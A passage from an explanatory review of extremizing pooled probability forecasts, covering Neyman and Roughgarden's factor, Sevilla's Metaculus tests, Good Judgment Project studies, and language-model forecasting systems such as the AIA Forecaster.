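| Linear or logarithmic pool | 65% |
| Extremizing probabilities from a 30% prior | 75% |
| Extremizing log-odds from a 30% prior | 74% |
| Extremizing log-odds from even odds | 69% |
| Adding both log-odds updates to a 30% prior | 89% |

Here the choice of prior matters much more than the choice of scale. If the websites' forecasts were 40% and 45% instead, the prior would even determine whether extremizing raises or lowers the pooled forecast. The logarithmic pool would be 42%, and extremizing its log-odds would raise it to 46% with a 30% prior but lower it to 40% with a 50% prior.

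### Neyman's reservations

Neyman raised three concerns when Sevilla showed him a draft. The first was that the approximation ratio may not be the right thing to maximize. He suggested measuring the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true probability instead, which is the expected loss in logarithmic score from reporting the combined forecast rather than the truth. The two measures can differ greatly for rare events. Suppose a large group's logarithmic pool is 1%, and that is exactly right. Extremizing by a factor of √3 from even odds lowers it to 0.035%. This increases the expected squared error by only about 1% but the expected logarithmic loss by about 43%. A guarantee about squared error therefore offers little protection for rare events, where extremizing log-odds can do the most damage.

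His second concern was that the prior has no clear meaning for probability forecasts, since the method was designed for estimates of real-valued quantities. A one-off political event, for example, may not have an obvious base rate. A reader of Sevilla's post suggested substituting either an earlier forecast of the same question or the forecasts of well-calibrated people who know little about the subject.

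Finally, Neyman argued that the factor should ultimately come from data, with the theory only as guidance.

### A contest with overconfident forecasters

The theorems assume that forecasters reason perfectly, but the forecasters in *Pseudorandomness contest: prizes, results and analysis*, another post on *Unexpected Values*, did not. Neyman asked 62 people to each write 150 zeros and ones that looked random. He mixed their strings with 62 that a computer had generated, and 27 entrants gave a probability that each string was the computer's. Every entrant was overconfident. Fourteen scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time, and on average the entrants would have done best by moving their forecasts about halfway toward 50%.

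Neyman used the quadratic rule because he didn't want slightly worse calibration at the extremes to outweigh a better ability to spot fakes. Under the logarithmic rule, the winning team would have scored minus infinity, because it gave a probability of zero to three strings that really were random. The runner-up would have won under that rule even if Neyman had counted those zeros as 1%.

One reader calculated that the plain average of the entries would have scored 19.5, level with fourth place, and that moving it toward 50% would have raised the score to 19.8. Half the strings were random, so the prior was 50%, and extremizing the average away from it would have lowered the score. The entrants had all studied the same strings, so they had little separate evidence to combine. Some had also exaggerated on purpose. The quadratic rule rewards honesty when an entrant wants to maximize their expected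 score, but one entrant accepted a lower expected score for a better chance of finishing first.

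## How extremizing has done on resolved questions

Researchers had good results extremizing geopolitical forecasts years before Neyman and Roughgarden derived their factor. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues used forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. They assumed that people's log-odds understate the evidence by a constant factor, apart from random error, and estimated that factor from questions with known answers.

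The extremized mean of the log-odds had the best Brier score of the methods they compared. The plain mean of the log-odds scored worse than that but better than both the mean and the median of the probabilities. Sevilla puts the best factor between 1.16 and 3.92. That range includes Neyman and Roughgarden's limit of √3, but it is wide enough that extremizing an average of 70% gives 73% with the lowest factor and 97% with the highest.

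In *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, a later study of the Good Judgment Project, Powell, Satopää and colleagues used many more questions: 462 of the project's, each with about 500 forecasters. They also guarded better against hindsight by dividing the questions into ten parts and scoring each part using a factor fitted to the other nine. Extremizing lowered the Brier score of the average forecast from 0.098 to 0.061 and improved the forecast on about 85% of the questions.

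The fitted factor was about 3.4, roughly twice √3. Starting from even odds, √3 turns an average of 70% into 81%, while 3.4 turns it into 95%. Such a large factor worked because the average was already on the right side of 50% for 91% of the questions. But it also produced a few very bad forecasts. Powell and colleagues found that the more accurate methods also tended to make the more extreme errors.

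Extremizing with fitted parameters can correct for more than missing information. Powell and colleagues fitted a constant as well as a factor, so they in effect estimated the point to push forecasts away from. When they repeated the exercise on 500 general-knowledge statements, that point was above 50%. Half the statements were true, so the base rate can't explain this. People had tended to believe false statements that sounded plausible, and the constant corrected for that tendency.

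The spread of the forecasts was also useful, because a small minority that disagreed sharply with everyone else was often right. Moving the forecast toward such minorities further lowered the Brier score on the geopolitical questions, to 0.046. The fitted factor rose to 4.8, since an aggregator can trust the average more when no well-informed minority disagrees with it.

### Superforecasters

Forecasts from the Good Judgment Project's best forecasters, who worked together and shared information, often needed little or no extremizing. But more recent data on superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, suggest an extremizing factor well above 1.

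In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested a range of extremizing factors on ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions drawn from prediction markets and public data series. They applied each factor to the median forecast of about eight superforecasters per question, and 1.72 performed best. Neyman and Roughgarden's formula gives a similar factor for eight experts, 1.60, but this may be a coincidence, because their formula is designed for the worst case, while 1.72 was chosen using the answers.

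The superforecasters' factor is about half of the 3.4 that Powell and colleagues found for a much broader crowd. Overlapping information could explain the difference, but the studies also used different questions, and one extremized the mean of hundreds of forecasts while the other extremized the median of eight.

Random error could also explain some of it. On the same ForecastBench questions, using the median instead of the mean improved the general public's Brier score from 0.1586 to 0.1450, but the superforecasters' only from 0.1123 to 0.1110. Random errors pull the mean, but not the median, toward 50%, so an ordinary crowd's mean may need more extremizing partly because its members make more such errors, regardless of what information they share.

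### Metaculus

Sevilla ran the first test of Neyman and Roughgarden's extremizing factor in December 2021, on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. He applied it to log-odds and gave more weight to recent forecasts, as Metaculus does. Lower is better in both columns of the table.

| Method | Brier score | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
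| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Mean of log-odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Mean of log-odds, extremized by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, from even odds | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, from a 36% base rate | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Metaculus's own prediction (774 questions only) | 0.111 | 0.361 |

The most impressive result is that the two methods that extremize from even odds tied. Sevilla chose a factor of 1.55 because it gave nearly the best logarithmic score on these same questions. Neyman and Roughgarden took their factor from a theorem and it did just as well, so overfitting can't explain its success.

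The best score in the table is harder to trust because it uses the 36% base rate, which is the share of these same questions that resolved yes. Nobody could have known that share when the forecasts were made. Sevilla argued that the rate was fairly stable after resampling the questions at random and tracking the running share of yes answers, but he called this weak evidence. Random resampling can't detect a change over time, and a running share moves slowly once it covers hundreds of questions.

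Sevilla gave no margins of error, so it is unclear whether a gap of 0.005 would hold on new questions. Metaculus's own prediction covered only 774 of the questions, which may have been easier or harder than the rest. Weighting by recency improved the score more than extremizing did. It lowered the Brier score of the mean log-odds from 0.130 to 0.116, and extremizing away from even odds then lowered it by another 0.005.

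An earlier comparison by Simon M, a reader of Sevilla's posts, had been less favorable. It covered about 850 Metaculus questions, with a median of 78 forecasters each, and used a factor of 2.5. Extremizing barely improved the Brier score, from 0.117 to 0.116, and worsened the logarithmic loss from 0.371 to 0.387. Neyman suggested a smaller factor, and when Sevilla tried 1.5, the extremized forecast scored best.

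Simon M was not persuaded. He argued that unless a crowd is perfectly calibrated, some factor will always improve its past forecasts, and that this doesn't show the same factor will improve its future ones. By Metaculus's measure, the community had been 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% since, so extremizing might have been correcting a bias that had mostly disappeared. He also thought extremizing made less sense on a platform where forecasters can see one another's predictions, since their forecasts are then less independent.

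Sevilla replied that 1.5 also worked on the latest 330 questions. He thought there was about a 70% chance that extremizing would win on the next hundred questions if the aggregator used the factor that had worked best on the previous hundred. Simon M then tried this procedure on past questions, using only earlier results for each forecast. Over the last 200 or so, the extremized forecast was barely ahead of the median and the plain mean of the log-odds. This test is fairer than choosing one factor for the whole data set, and it gives much weaker support for extremizing.

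Simon M's data also complicate the case for the 36% base rate. He found that Metaculus users overestimated how many questions would resolve yes, and that a pool with slightly lower forecasts did better. But replacing even odds with a 36% prior makes every extremized forecast higher, turning 50% into about 60%. Both findings can be right if extremizing from even odds had pushed the many forecasts below 50% down too far. In that case, the base rate helped by partly correcting this, and the improvement doesn't show that 36% was the forecasters' actual prior.

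At the time of these tests, the Metaculus community prediction was a median that gave more weight to recent forecasts, without extremizing. Sevilla's table also includes a separate prediction that Metaculus calculated by a proprietary method. This method had the best scores in Simon M's comparison, but he noted that it had done worse on more recent questions.

Sevilla's version of the rule has since become available in the R package aggutils, which Hickman and Jacobs (2023) document in *Utilities for Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts*. The package's function for the rule has no setting for the prior, so it always extremizes away from even odds.

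The package also offers a method that does the opposite of extremizing. If the average is above 50%, it drops the highest tenth of the forecasts, and if the average is below 50%, it drops the lowest tenth. Hickman and Jacobs say this goes against the usual advice but performs well when some forecasters in the crowd are overconfident.

### Forecasts by language models

The AIA Forecaster, a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, asks ten language-model agents the same question and combines their answers. The agents search the news independently. A supervisor agent then looks into their disagreements, and a final step multiplies the log-odds of the combined forecast by √3. Alur and colleagues cite Neyman and Roughgarden for this number. They call the step Platt scaling, a general method for recalibrating probabilities that multiplies the log-odds by one number and can add another.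 When nothing is added, Platt scaling is the same as extremizing from even odds.

On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single run had a Brier score of 0.1182 and the average of ten had 0.1140. Extremizing the mean of the log-odds by √3 gave 0.1085, and Platt scaling with the same factor gave 0.1076. Fitting the factor to other ForecastBench questions gave a slightly better 0.1071, but fitting it to a different collection of questions gave 0.1104, worse than either result with √3. The best factor in hindsight was 2.27, but Alur and colleagues chose not to use it because it might suit only this benchmark.

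Their reason for extremizing is different from Neyman and Roughgarden's. They think language models hedge, probably because of how developers train them, and give 60% when they should give 85%. Ten runs of one model may find different news articles, but they share the same training and tendency to hedge. Extremizing could help such a system even if every run used the same evidence, because it would correct this shared bias.

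One of their examples shows how hard it is to tell hedging from a sensible use of the prior. The model forecast whether an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month. The index had risen in about 61% of past months, and the model used this base rate and the current evidence to produce a forecast of 60%. The index did rise, and Alur and colleagues present the forecast as hedging. But the model's analysis of the evidence gave almost no reason to depart from the base rate. Extremizing from even odds turns the 60% into 67%, while extremizing from the base rate leaves it almost unchanged.

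The test also used questions that had already resolved, and Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of the search results revealed information from after the forecast date. A leaked answer puts a forecast on the right side of 50%, where extremizing improves it, so leaks could exaggerate the benefit. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of its own research and other work on machine forecasting, Metaculus doubts that such tests can show that machines match superforecasters, though it considers Alur and colleagues' report the most careful of those claiming they do.

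The same factor made forecasts worse in a newer test, which shares an author with the AIA Forecaster report. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested the language model GPT-5.1, with a search tool, on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542, while averaging ten runs improved it to 0.1417.

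However, Yuan and colleagues extremized single runs, not the average of ten. A single run contains random errors that averaging would reduce, and extremizing magnifies them. Neyman and Roughgarden's formula gives a factor of 1 for one expert, so their rule would have left these forecasts unchanged. GPT-5.1 may also hedge less than o3, the older model behind the AIA Forecaster. The result is good evidence against applying √3 to any language model's forecast by default, but it doesn't test the rule for combining several forecasts.

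Extremizing also made related forecasts less consistent. Yuan and colleagues had the model forecast sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. Extremizing raised their measure of how badly the forecasts broke such constraints by 28%. The cause is extremizing away from even odds. With three equally likely outcomes, doing this by a factor of √3 lowers each forecast from 33% to 23%, so the three add up to only 69%. Extremizing away from a prior of one third would have left them unchanged.

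Results from live tournaments favor recalibration, though not necessarily extremizing. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Platt scaling improved the Brier score of bots on Metaculus by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. But Platt scaling makes forecasts more cautious when the fitted multiplier is below 1. Among the bots that won prizes in the fall 2025 tournament, those that capped their highest and lowest forecasts tended to score better. The review suggests that one very confident mistake, such as treating an open question as already resolved, can wipe out a season's gains.

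Recalibration can also distort comparisons between machines and people. In one study that the review discusses, a language-model system had a Brier score of 0.0999 on 177 Metaculus questions, and the human crowd had 0.0952. Platt scaling improved the system's score to 0.0934, apparently enough to beat the crowd, but the researchers had not rescaled the crowd's forecasts. Alur and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling the superforecasters' forecasts too. Their system stayed ahead even when they rescaled the superforecasters' forecasts by the best factor for them and the system's by √3.

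Some strong systems only average their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, asked the benchmark's two best outside teams about their methods. According to its article *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, xAI gave its model the question and some search tools, generated eight forecasts and averaged them.

With enough past questions, an aggregator can learn how to combine particular models instead of using a fixed factor. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,121 pairs of models on ForecastBench. They fitted a weight for each model on half of the questions and tested the pair on the other half. The weights didn't have to add up to 1, so the fitted pools could extremize or do the reverse. Peng and colleagues then compared each pair with a stronger single model that had answered the same questions.

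Fitting the weights helped much more on probabilities than on log-odds. The fitted linear pool matched or beat the stronger model for 28% of the pairs, compared with 6% for the plain average. On the log-odds scale, fitting raised the share only from 5% to 7%. This may be partly because the log-odds pool had no term for the prior, so when both models gave the same forecast, it could only move that forecast toward or away from 50%. The linear pool could lower every forecast by using weights that added to less than 1, which helps if the models overestimate how often the answer is yes. Peng and colleagues did not include Neyman and Roughgarden's factor among the fixed rules they tested.
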